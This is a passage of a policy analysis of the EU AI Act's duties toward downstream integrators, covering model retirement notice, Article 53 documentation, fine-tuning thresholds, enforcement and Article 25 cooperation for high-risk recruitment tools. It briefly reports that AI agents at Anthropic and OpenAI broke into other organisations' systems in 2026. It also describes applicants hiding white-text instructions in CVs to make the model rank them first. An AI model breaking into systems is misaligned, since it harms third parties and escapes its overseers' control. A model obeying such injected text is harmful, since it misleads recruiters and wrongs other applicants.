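Retirement is the most predictable change, and providers give the clearest promises about it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, down from the six months it promised in 2024 for all but its oldest models. It gave about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025. It also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, which helps integrators choose a model that will last.

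How much notice an integrator gets before a model is retired depends on the host as well as the developer. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions of Claude they host. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives 14 days' notice by email, after which requests fail. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026) sets 28 April as the end date for Claude Sonnet 3.7, more than two months after Anthropic retired it on its own service. Before signing with a host, an integrator should compare these notice periods with the time it needs to test a replacement.

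Promises about smaller changes are weaker. Anthropic keeps a dated public log of changes to its API and promises in its *Trust & Compliance Center* to send an email when the commercial terms or usage policy change. Neither commits it to announcing every update to its routers or filters. Announcing all of them would overwhelm integrators with notices, so a duty to announce only those that measurably change the model's replies would be more useful.

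Customers can also keep their own records. They can export their usage by model, and Anthropic's API reports which filter blocked a request and whether another model answered instead. According to Anthropic, API customers must turn on this switching themselves, so an integrator can choose to receive an error rather than a reply from a model it has not tested. These records would show a switch to Opus 4.8, but they would not have revealed that requests were sent to the wrong servers in 2025. Integrators whose products count as high-risk under EU law also need logs for legal reasons.

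Each firm in the chain also has to pass notice on. For example, Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model. The 60 days therefore have to cover everyone's work. If the software company spends six weeks choosing and testing a replacement, the water company has about two and a half weeks to check the new assistant before the old one stops working.

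## The EU duty to document general-purpose models for integrators

EU law gives integrators a right to information that does not depend on their contract with the provider. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep two files on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. The first file is for regulators, who must ask for it, and covers how the provider trained and tested the model, including "the results of its evaluation". The second, required by Article 53(1)(b), is for integrators. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Providers may still protect their trade secrets.

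According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That amount of training is typical of a model with one billion parameters, so the duty reaches well beyond the leading laboratories. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and some of those models are retired before then. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and retired it in June 2026, so it probably never owed integrators documentation for that model.

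The Act does not apply in Wales, so suppose that the software company also sells its assistant to a water utility in Ireland, whose customers write in English or Irish, and that the model is as weak in Irish as in Welsh.

### Annex XII, item by item

Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum contents of the integrators' file. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists 11 items:

| Item | What it could tell the software company |
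|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the types of system the model can go into | Whether the provider had customer service in mind |
| Acceptable use policies | What the assistant must not do |
| Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is and where to get it |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware or software | Whether it can look up a bill in a database |
| Versions of relevant software | Whether the company's own programs are compatible |
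| Architecture and number of parameters | Roughly what the model costs to run |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Whether a customer can send a photograph of a meter |
| Licence | Whether the company may sell a product built on the model |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | How to connect the model |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether a long complaint will fit |
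| Type, origin and curation of the data for training, testing and validation | Whether the text came from the web, and how the provider filtered it |

A firm needs most of this information to connect a model and use it lawfully. Only the last item has much to do with inherited flaws, and it covers the data used in the tests. The list does not include test results, known weaknesses or typical failures.

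### The Code of Practice and its form

Many providers meet the duty through the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Providers that have not signed owe integrators the same documentation but must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

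Signatories can document each model on the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Each field is marked for one or more of the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), national authorities, and integrators. Providers should make the integrators' fields available without being asked. The AI Office and national authorities must request theirs, and national authorities must do so through the AI Office.

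| Subject | Integrators, unasked | Regulators only, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, model name and versions, release dates, any models it was made from | Proof of authenticity, such as a file's hash |
| Design | General architecture, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs, a range for the number of parameters | Main design choices and the reasons for them, exact number of parameters |
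| Distribution and licence | Channels open to integrators, type of licence, any extra assets on offer, such as evaluation code | Channels in use in the EU and the access each gives, link to the licence |
| Use | Use policy, intended uses, suitable types of system, technical means of integration, hardware, software | Nothing further |
| Training process | Nothing | Stages, methods, key decisions and the reasons for them |
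| Data | Type, broad source, curation methods | How the provider obtained and chose it, amount, languages and subjects covered, checks for unsuitable sources, measures against bias |
| Computing and energy | Nothing | Training time, computation and energy for training, computation in use |

Some of these choices are hard to explain. Annex XII calls for the number of parameters, but the form gives integrators only one of eight ranges, the highest being "more than a trillion". Integrators also don't get the hash, although a firm that downloads a model needs it to check its copy. The most serious omission is the description of the data's "scope and main characteristics", which includes language. A company selling an Irish-speaking assistant isn't automatically told whether the model was trained on Irish text, although a regulator can ask for that information.

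An integrator can, however, request further information. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), held in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, signatories must provide it if the integrator needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. They must do so within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, and trade secrets again limit what they must disclose. They must also publish contact details for such requests, keep the documentation current and retain old versions for ten years after the model reaches the market.

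### Would the packet reveal bad Irish?

The software company would learn from the completed form that the model handles text, that customer support is an intended use, and that the training data came from sources such as web crawling and private datasets. The form might also include 300 words on how the provider cleaned the data. None of this would give the company a reason to test the model separately in Irish.

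Some other fields would help the company find flaws. One field names the models this one was made from, so the company could look up their known problems. If the provider offers its evaluation code, it must list the code in the form and explain how to get it, which could let the company repeat a test. But the form has no field for the filters, routers or numerical precision of a hosted service, so even a perfectly maintained file would not have covered Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025.

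If the company suspects a problem and uses the 14-day procedure, its best request would be a narrow one for the share of Irish in the training text and any test results in Irish, with the questions and scoring rules. The provider might reply that it has never tested the model in Irish, which would be useful to know. The commitment covers information, so it probably does not oblige the provider to run a new test or to let the company query the model cheaply. The procedure also depends on the company thinking to ask about Irish.

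Article 53 can be read either way on whether a provider must hand over test results it already holds, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The wording better supports a duty to hand them over, because the paragraph on the integrators' file requires a "good understanding" of the model's limitations and makes Annex XII only the minimum. A firm could hardly gain a good understanding of a model's limits in Irish, for example, from its release date, licence and file formats. A provider could argue that lawmakers left evaluation results out of that paragraph on purpose, since they are mentioned in the paragraph on the regulators' file. A signatory to the Code could also point to its completed form, although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

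The form has no field for evaluation results, even in the regulators' columns. For the most advanced models, a separate chapter of the Code covers the additional documentation that goes to the AI Office. Providers of other models could complete the form without recording the evaluation results that Article 53 requires in the regulators' file.

The missing results matter most to integrators whose products count as high-risk. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley et al., 2025) summarises the documentation the Act requires for such systems, including testing procedures, performance metrics and risk management. An integrator can test its finished product, but it cannot describe how the laboratory tested the model unless the laboratory tells it. Article 25 also entitles makers of high-risk systems to help from their suppliers. Makers of other products, such as an ordinary customer service assistant, have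 to rely mainly on the words "good understanding".

### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models need not prepare either file. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. According to the European Commission, the provider also cannot charge for the model. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

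The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities at that level if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

The exemption spares volunteers work that many could not do, but it can leave integrators without information about how a model was trained. For example, a company that downloads an exempt model can test how well it handles Irish, but has no right under Article 53(1)(b) to be told how much Irish the developer used in training or which tests the model failed. The public summary of training content may help a little.

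The Act also leaves unclear how open a model must be to qualify for the exemption, according to the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whom Teichmann (2026) cites in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. Responsible-AI licences may not qualify, because they restrict how people use the model.

### When an integrator becomes a provider

An integrator that changes a model enough becomes the provider of the modified version and owes documentation to others. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

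A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes during training. For a real starting figure, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, note that AI21 Labs disclosed training computation of $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 2024. A third of that is $2 \times 10^{23}$. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has 100 billion parameters, and that the software company fine-tunes all of them on 5,000 customer messages of 200 tokens each, going through the messages three times. That makes 3 million tokens, so

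$$C \approx 6 \times 10^{11} \times 3 \times 10^{6} = 1.8 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

The company would have to do about 110,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. That would take about 330 billion tokens, far more text than a water utility's customers will ever write.

The calculation requires a figure that integrators often lack, because the form reserves training computation for regulators. AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing it by 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, an integrator that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it should use a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP as its threshold for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. In this example, if the provider did not disclose the figure, the customer's threshold would fall by a factor of six, from $2 \times 10^{23}$ to about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, but the customer would still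 be far below it.

Even an integrator that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the new training data. The European Commission expects the vast majority of developers to stay below this high threshold.

Computation is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed, since even brief training on harmless examples can weaken refusals. Suppose a reseller fine-tunes a laboratory's model on messages from utilities, weakens its refusals without noticing, and sells the result to the software company. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, the reseller owes no Article 53 file. The software company has a right to the laboratory's file, which describes the original model, but not to documentation of the fine-tuning that weakened its refusals.

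Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, points out that the threshold is only an "indicative criterion" and that other evidence could show a significant change. It also notes that the guidelines do not explain how to treat several small modifications that together pass one third. Teichmann wants further guidance, perhaps based on how much the model's behaviour changes or whether the new use is high-risk. A behavioural test would cover the reseller, but firms would find it harder to apply than a calculation. The reseller would also first have to run the safety tests it had skipped.

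An integrator can also become a model's provider without altering the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this happens when it builds a product on a model whose maker has explicitly excluded use in the EU, then sells that product there. The integrator would then have to document a model it did not help train.

### Enforcement since August 2026

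Nobody could enforce the duty in its first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 91* page shows that the Commission can demand everything a provider has drawn up under Article 53, so it could compare the file that integrators receive with the fuller one kept for regulators.

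Integrators can trigger such a check themselves by using their right under Article 89(2) to complain about a model's provider. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) page, published on 31 July, explains how. The software company would email a signed form, which could be in Irish. It would have to explain why it qualifies as an integrator, identify the provider, describe the facts and name the provisions it believes the provider has broken. Supporting evidence is welcome but not required. The Irish utility could not use this channel, and the general tool for complaints about AI systems excludes Articles 53 to 55, according to the Commission's page on it.

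Complainants cannot be anonymous. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but a dispute over an unanswered request may involve facts that only one customer could know. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page notes that the rules for proceedings that may end in a fine cover both access to the file and protection of confidential information. A small firm whose product depends on one supplier has good reason to hesitate before complaining, especially if that supplier can suspend its account without notice. The right to complain belongs to integrators, so a trade association cannot simply complain for them. The Commission's page gives no deadline for a decision.

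The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

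Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some makers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, after they had failed to publish a training summary or answer informal questions.

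The Commission's later steps followed the safety incidents of summer 2026, when agents at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission questioned both companies in October, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it did so again in November. By 6 December it was still assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

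None of these reports mentions a question about the documentation for integrators, a complaint from an integrator or a fine. The Commission's priorities are understandable, since an AI agent that breaks into a company's systems is more urgent than a missing paragraph about Irish in that documentation. But they leave enforcement of the duty to integrators dependent on complaints from firms that have reason not to make them.

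### What providers publish and what integrators receive

Integrators also learn from what providers publish for everyone. The best measure of this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba made up a middle group that averaged 36.

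The fall is partly due to the 2025 edition replacing many indicators, making several stricter, and adding companies that had never taken part. But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its training computation. The Index scored models that are now out of date, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, and it predates enforcement, so the scores reflect what companies disclosed when they faced no fines.

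The results on testing are more useful to integrators than the averages. Companies usually publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, which is more than Annex XII requires, but they explain little about their methods and seldom give enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without being good at the task, so an integrator cannot tell how far to trust a high score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that results on responsible-AI tests are rare for the leading models.

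Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code works, since companies that were already more open may have been more likely to sign. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than those that sell to consumers, which suggests customers who ask for information get some of it.

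The Index does not cover what providers send privately to integrators, and there appears to be no public count of the packets sent, the requests made or the replies that met the 14-day deadline. The closest evidence concerns the public training summary, which Article 53 also requires. Euractiv reports that many laboratories had published only cursory summaries or none. Providers may take more care over documents for paying customers, but in the first year they had little to fear if they did not, because the AI Office had said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. A small company could find out more without much difficulty by sending all 21 signatories the same question about Irish and counting the answers after two weeks.

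### Too thin, or too much work?

The European Commission maintains that the mandatory documentation gives integrators enough information, and its list of what they receive closely follows Annex XII. Teichmann also concludes that integrators will get what they need, comparing the documentation to a model card with performance benchmarks, results for different groups of people, and known failure modes. Annex XII requires none of those three things, so his conclusion depends on providers doing more than the minimum. He recognises that the arrangement relies heavily on the quality and completeness of what the provider writes.

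A better defence of the packet is that no standard file could cover every product's needs. The maker of a legal research tool needs different test results from the maker of a water company's assistant, and each can request them through the 14-day procedure. That is a good reason to have the procedure, but not to leave out facts that nearly every integrator could use, such as the languages in the training data and the tests the model did badly on.

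Others worry that EU rules already require too much of AI companies. Teichmann links this complaint to the debate on competitiveness that followed Mario Draghi's report on the EU economy. The Commission replies that it has exempted most open-source developers and nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. The form is also short. The written fields for integrators have a combined recommended length of about 1,120 words, and the fields meant only for regulators add another 1,900. Filling it in is a few days' work for a company that has just trained a general-purpose model, provided it kept records along the way.

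Answering individual requests could take more work, since a popular model may have many thousands of integrators, each able to ask its own questions. Providers can reduce that work by publishing answers once, which the Code already encourages them to consider. Secrecy is a stronger objection for some facts than for others. A competitor may gain a great deal from a detailed method for choosing and cleaning data, but very little from knowing what share of the training text is in Irish.

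The Commission could add the missing items without a new law. Article 53(6) lets it amend Annex XII in response to technological developments through a delegated act, a faster procedure for updating technical details. It could require providers to give integrators the description of languages and subjects, and a summary of test results with the methods behind them. For providers that already prepare both for regulators, the extra work would mostly be deciding what to remove before sharing them.

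## The EU duty to cooperate with makers of high-risk systems

Article 25 of the AI Act lets a company that builds a high-risk product claim technical access and help in meeting its own legal duties from its suppliers, in addition to the standard file that Article 53 requires. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, changed parts of Article 25. The European Commission publishes the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page.

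The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. Suppose a small firm, the toolmaker, sells employers a program for screening job applications. The program sends each CV and the job description to a laboratory's general-purpose model, with instructions to score the match, and gives the recruiter a ranked shortlist with reasons. The recruiter then decides whom to interview. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through how the law applies to such a tool with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They turned the Act's technical requirements into 94 checks and 488 questions, such as which languages the tool supports and which features of a CV its maker assumes will predict performance at work. They have not yet tested the questions on real products, but the exercise shows how often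 a toolmaker needs facts that only the laboratory has.

### Who becomes the provider

The "provider" of a high-risk system has most of the duties under the Act. It must assess the system before selling it, declare that the system complies with the law, and correct it if it does not. Under Article 25(1), a firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or gives an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

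A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by using an existing system for a new purpose, even if it makes no technical change. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to rank job applicants. Schnurr is less sure about a company that licenses an assistant for all its staff, some of whom use it to summarise CVs. If that counted as a new purpose, many ordinary employers would become providers without intending to.

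The toolmaker's customers can also become providers. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's personnel department then uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification, so the retailer would become the provider and the toolmaker would have to help it comply.

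An update from the laboratory could also count as a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a new model version scores CVs differently, the toolmaker may have to assess its product again. It can reduce this risk by describing the updates it expects in its first assessment, and under the Commission's general guide to product rules, it need not repeat tests on anything the change does not affect. Even so, the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives before retiring a model would leave little time for a new assessment.

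### The 2024 and 2026 texts compared

| Point | 2024 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Help the original provider owes a new provider (paragraph 2) | Necessary information, reasonably expected technical access, other assistance | The same, including where relevant: technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation |
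| Effect of the opt-out in paragraph 2 | No duty to hand over documentation | No duty to cooperate or to hand over documentation |
| Suppliers that must make a written agreement (paragraph 4) | Those supplying AI systems, tools, services, components or processes | The same, with AI models now named |
| Start date for recruitment tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start date for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

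The list in paragraph 2 includes known weaknesses, the most serious omission from the Article 53 file. A supplier can no longer plausibly argue that "necessary information" excludes the product's failures. Cooperation now also explicitly includes access for testing, although the word "targeted" leaves the amount of access open to dispute.

A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 opt-out mentioned only documentation, so a new provider might have argued that the supplier still had to help in other ways, but the 2026 wording removes that argument. If the toolmaker made the system high-risk anyway, it would still become the provider, with all of a provider's duties but no right to help under paragraph 2, so it needs to read the supplier's terms before building. Schnurr points out that nobody has settled what form the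 supplier's statement must take, where it must appear, or whether the supplier must also back it with technical safeguards.

Paragraph 2 concerns AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from the models inside them. The paragraph clearly covers a toolmaker that repurposes a finished chat assistant. A toolmaker that writes its own program around a bare model is the provider of a new system from the start, so it has to rely on paragraph 4. The boundary is unclear for hosted models, which come with filters, routers and sometimes the laboratory's own instructions. A toolmaker could reasonably argue that this whole package is a system.

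Paragraph 4 requires the toolmaker and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the toolmaker needs to comply fully with the Act. The "generally acknowledged state of the art" sets the standard for what the supplier must provide. Unlike paragraph 2, paragraph 4 has no opt-out, but it does not list what the agreement must include. Article 25 sets no deadline for the agreement and does not cover what happens if the two sides cannot agree.

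Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from paragraph 4, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. This exemption is narrower than the one in Article 53, which covers most open-source models. A toolmaker that downloads an open model is legally entitled to an agreement with the model's developer, but may have trouble finding someone to sign it.

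The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the rules for recruitment tools were due to apply. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until December 2027, then, a toolmaker has to bargain for the laboratory's help.

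### What the toolmaker must show and what it may ask for

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out most of the toolmaker's duties. Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) suggests what a supplier might provide for each duty. The table applies these suggestions to the recruitment tool.

| Duty | What the toolmaker must show | What only the laboratory knows | What the toolmaker may ask for |
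|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | It has identified foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduced them to an acceptable level | Risks it found before release, and what it did about them | The types of risk found, the measures taken, the scope of the tests |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Its data is relevant and representative, and it has checked the data for bias | What the model learned from, and what was missing | Type and general content of the data, quality and bias checks, known gaps |
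| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | The tool is accurate enough, performs consistently and resists manipulation | How results vary between versions and kinds of input; weaknesses that attackers could use | Test results and methods, conditions that make the model worse, notice of updates |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | The tool records events, and the toolmaker keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Which version, filter and server handled each CV | Whether such records exist, and relevant extracts if something goes wrong |
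| Monitoring and incidents (Articles 20, 72 and 73) | It follows the tool in use, reports serious incidents, investigates them and corrects faults | Whether other customers have had the same failure | Quick answers, news of related incidents, fixes |

The toolmaker can do much of the testing itself. Article 9 requires it to test against measures and thresholds set in advance. Suppose it decides that the share of identical CVs shortlisted under different names should differ by no more than two percentage points. It runs 1,000 CVs through the tool twice, once under Irish names and once under Polish ones. The tool shortlists 300 with Irish names and 240 with Polish names, a gap of six points.

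The toolmaker could close this gap on its own by removing names before it sends CVs to the model. But the model may also mark down Polish universities or phrases common among Polish speakers of English. The test would not reveal this, because the two versions of each CV differed only in the name. If the laboratory already knew that its model underrated foreign qualifications, it could say so in one sentence, which could save the toolmaker weeks of searching and prevent the release of a tool that only seemed fixed.

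How much the toolmaker may ask about training data is less certain. Article 10 sets quality standards for training, validation and testing data, but only the standards for testing data apply if a firm develops its system without training a model. The tool that Punzi and colleagues consider uses another company's model without further training, and their checklist applies Article 10 to the CVs and job descriptions used as test data. A laboratory could therefore argue that the toolmaker doesn't need facts about the model's training to comply with Article 10.

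Schnurr, by contrast, suggests that suppliers should describe the training data of any model they trained that goes into a high-risk system. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, expect less of suppliers: the integrator relies on the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires, and documents only the data it controls. Their compliance software checks that the summary exists and is machine-readable, which would not tell the toolmaker whether the model had learned from many Polish CVs or hardly any. The toolmaker would do better to base its request on Article 9, which requires it to identify foreseeable risks whether or not it trained anything, because a gap in the training data is a reason to expect biased scores.

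Applicants may try to manipulate the tool, for example by hiding white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank them first. The laboratory probably knows how often its model obeys such instructions, and the toolmaker needs that figure to decide how carefully to clean each file. But if the laboratory published the details, dishonest applicants could use them too.

The toolmaker can log each CV, its own instructions and the model's reply, but these records might not reveal a fault in the laboratory's servers, such as the one that affected Anthropic's customers in 2025. Missing records also affect applicants. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision about her, and Punzi and colleagues point out that the employer has to be able to give one. An employer that received only a score and a paragraph of reasons from the toolmaker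 may have little else to tell the applicant.

If the tool discriminates, the toolmaker may have to report a serious incident, because the term covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The toolmaker must then investigate, but Schnurr notes that Article 73 does not require its suppliers to help. Any duty on the laboratory to help has to come from Article 25(4), so if the agreement covered documents but not incidents, the toolmaker would have to investigate a model it could not examine.

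### The CERRE proposals

Schnurr, a professor of information systems, wrote both papers in June 2026 for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, universities and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the series support or input. CERRE's corporate members also discussed the drafts with regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups in closed meetings. CERRE says the views are Schnurr's alone. But Microsoft has an interest in the subject, because it sells AI systems to other businesses and hosts models for them, and several of the proposals would limit what such suppliers owe.

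The proposals first address the route that information should take. Suppose the toolmaker builds on one company's office assistant, which runs on another company's model. In what Schnurr calls a bilateral arrangement, the toolmaker makes an agreement with each company. In a sequential arrangement, it deals only with the assistant's supplier, which gets whatever is needed from the model provider.

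Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the maker of the high-risk system and its suppliers. Schnurr accepts that this favours the bilateral reading but recommends the sequential one as more practical. If the assistant combined five models and called on ten outside services, the toolmaker would need 16 agreements under the bilateral reading and one under the sequential reading. The toolmaker might not know who some of these suppliers were, and the assistant might select some services only while running. Schnurr finds some support for his recommendation in Recital 88, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, which refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system".

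Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not specify what the laboratory owes the assistant's supplier. Under a sequential arrangement, the toolmaker's answers would therefore depend on a contract between those two firms, which it had not signed and might never see. Experience on Hugging Face is discouraging, since few applications preserved even their models' copyright notices. The arrangement would be more reliable if the toolmaker's contract required its supplier to obtain matching promises from every firm further up the chain.

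Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the toolmaker about the high-risk system. Other suppliers could rule out high-risk use in their terms of service. A supplier with a direct contract could not rely on a disclaimer if it marketed its product for recruitment, or otherwise knew of that use and accepted it.

Even a supplier with a duty to cooperate could decline some requests. The toolmaker would have to connect each request to a specific obligation under the Act, and could not demand more than current techniques allow. Schnurr suggests that the more a component affects the system's risks, the more the toolmaker should be able to ask about it. The toolmaker could then ask many questions about the model that scores the candidates, but few about a service that converts PDF files into text. Without these limits, a laboratory with thousands of customers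 could spend so much time on speculative questions that urgent ones had to wait. At a minimum, Schnurr suggests, the supplier should provide everything relevant to compliance that the toolmaker cannot reasonably find out for itself.

A right to ask questions is of little use to a toolmaker that does not know what to ask. Schnurr therefore wants agreements to combine "push", in which the supplier sends information unasked, with "pull", in which the toolmaker requests it. Push suits updates, newly discovered weaknesses and incidents at other companies, while pull works better for questions about the toolmaker's own case, such as why the model gives Polish applicants lower scores. Toolmakers should also send information back to the supplier, which may otherwise not learn that several recruitment tools have the same problem.

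### The case against a narrow duty

Schnurr limits the duty to contracting parties because he fears that rules for high-risk systems would otherwise spread to suppliers who don't know where their products are used. It would make little sense for a search engine to sign an agreement with every firm whose program might send it a query, but it would make sense for an AI lab to sign one with a firm that uses its model to rank the shortlist.

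The wording of Article 25(4) also counts against Schnurr's reading. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party supplying a model "used or integrated in" that system to make an agreement. On Schnurr's reading, this duty arises only if they already have a contract concerning that system, so a laboratory could escape it by refusing to discuss recruitment. Lawmakers put an opt-out in paragraph 2 but did not add one for model suppliers to paragraph 4, even when they amended both paragraphs in 2026 and added models to paragraph 4 by name. Schnurr's papers describe the text before these amendments and could not take them into account.

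If suppliers could opt out with a single sentence, most would be tempted to do so. Toolmakers would then have to negotiate an exception, find a supplier that accepts high-risk uses, or break the terms and risk losing access. This would have some benefits. A laboratory that has never tested its model on CVs helps its customers by warning them against that use, and some suppliers might compete for the business by offering better documentation. But Schnurr himself recognises that unequal power may prevent agreement and that voluntary cooperation may fail when an incident makes it necessary.

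A broad duty could also burden open-source developers. Because the exemption in paragraph 4 does not cover general-purpose models, a student who uploads a fine-tuned language model could in theory owe an agreement to every toolmaker that downloads it. The contract requirement would spare her, but Schnurr's own test of how much a component affects the risk offers a more precise solution. The Commission could interpret paragraph 4 as binding commercial suppliers of the main model once they know about the high-risk use, including when the customer tells them. Guidance could be more lenient toward volunteers and toward services that a program contacts only while it runs.

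Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that, for systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, duties based on disclosure by providers do not adequately deal with responsibility divided among many organisations. Neither reading would solve this problem. If an AI recruitment agent searched the web for applicants, wrote to them and rejected some, a failure might come from how several services interacted, and the toolmaker could find it only by testing the whole system.

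### Trade secrets

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A laboratory's model weights and its methods for selecting training data would normally qualify. Evidence of poor performance is a harder case. Schnurr notes that suppliers may regard it as sensitive because disclosure could affect competition, but the toolmaker may need it to show that its product is accurate.

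Under Article 25(5), paragraphs 2 and 3 do not override the protection of trade secrets. The provision omits paragraph 4, which contains the duty to make a written agreement, but includes paragraph 3, which only determines when a product manufacturer counts as the provider. This looks like a drafting error, but it may have little effect because Recital 88 also requires protection for suppliers' trade secrets.

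A laboratory can share a test report and still protect it. Sharing the report under a confidentiality agreement still counts as taking steps to keep it secret, so the laboratory normally keeps its legal rights. Punzi and colleagues accept that some restrictions may be proportionate but warn that in practice such restrictions reduce the evidence a toolmaker can use to show that its system complies.

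Schnurr proposes three channels for sharing information, depending on how sensitive it is. Suppliers would publish general facts, such as a model's purpose and main functions. They would share test results and answers about a particular product privately with the toolmaker, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The most sensitive material, such as internal procedures, data sources and security weaknesses, could go to a regulator or a trusted third party that would check it without passing it on.

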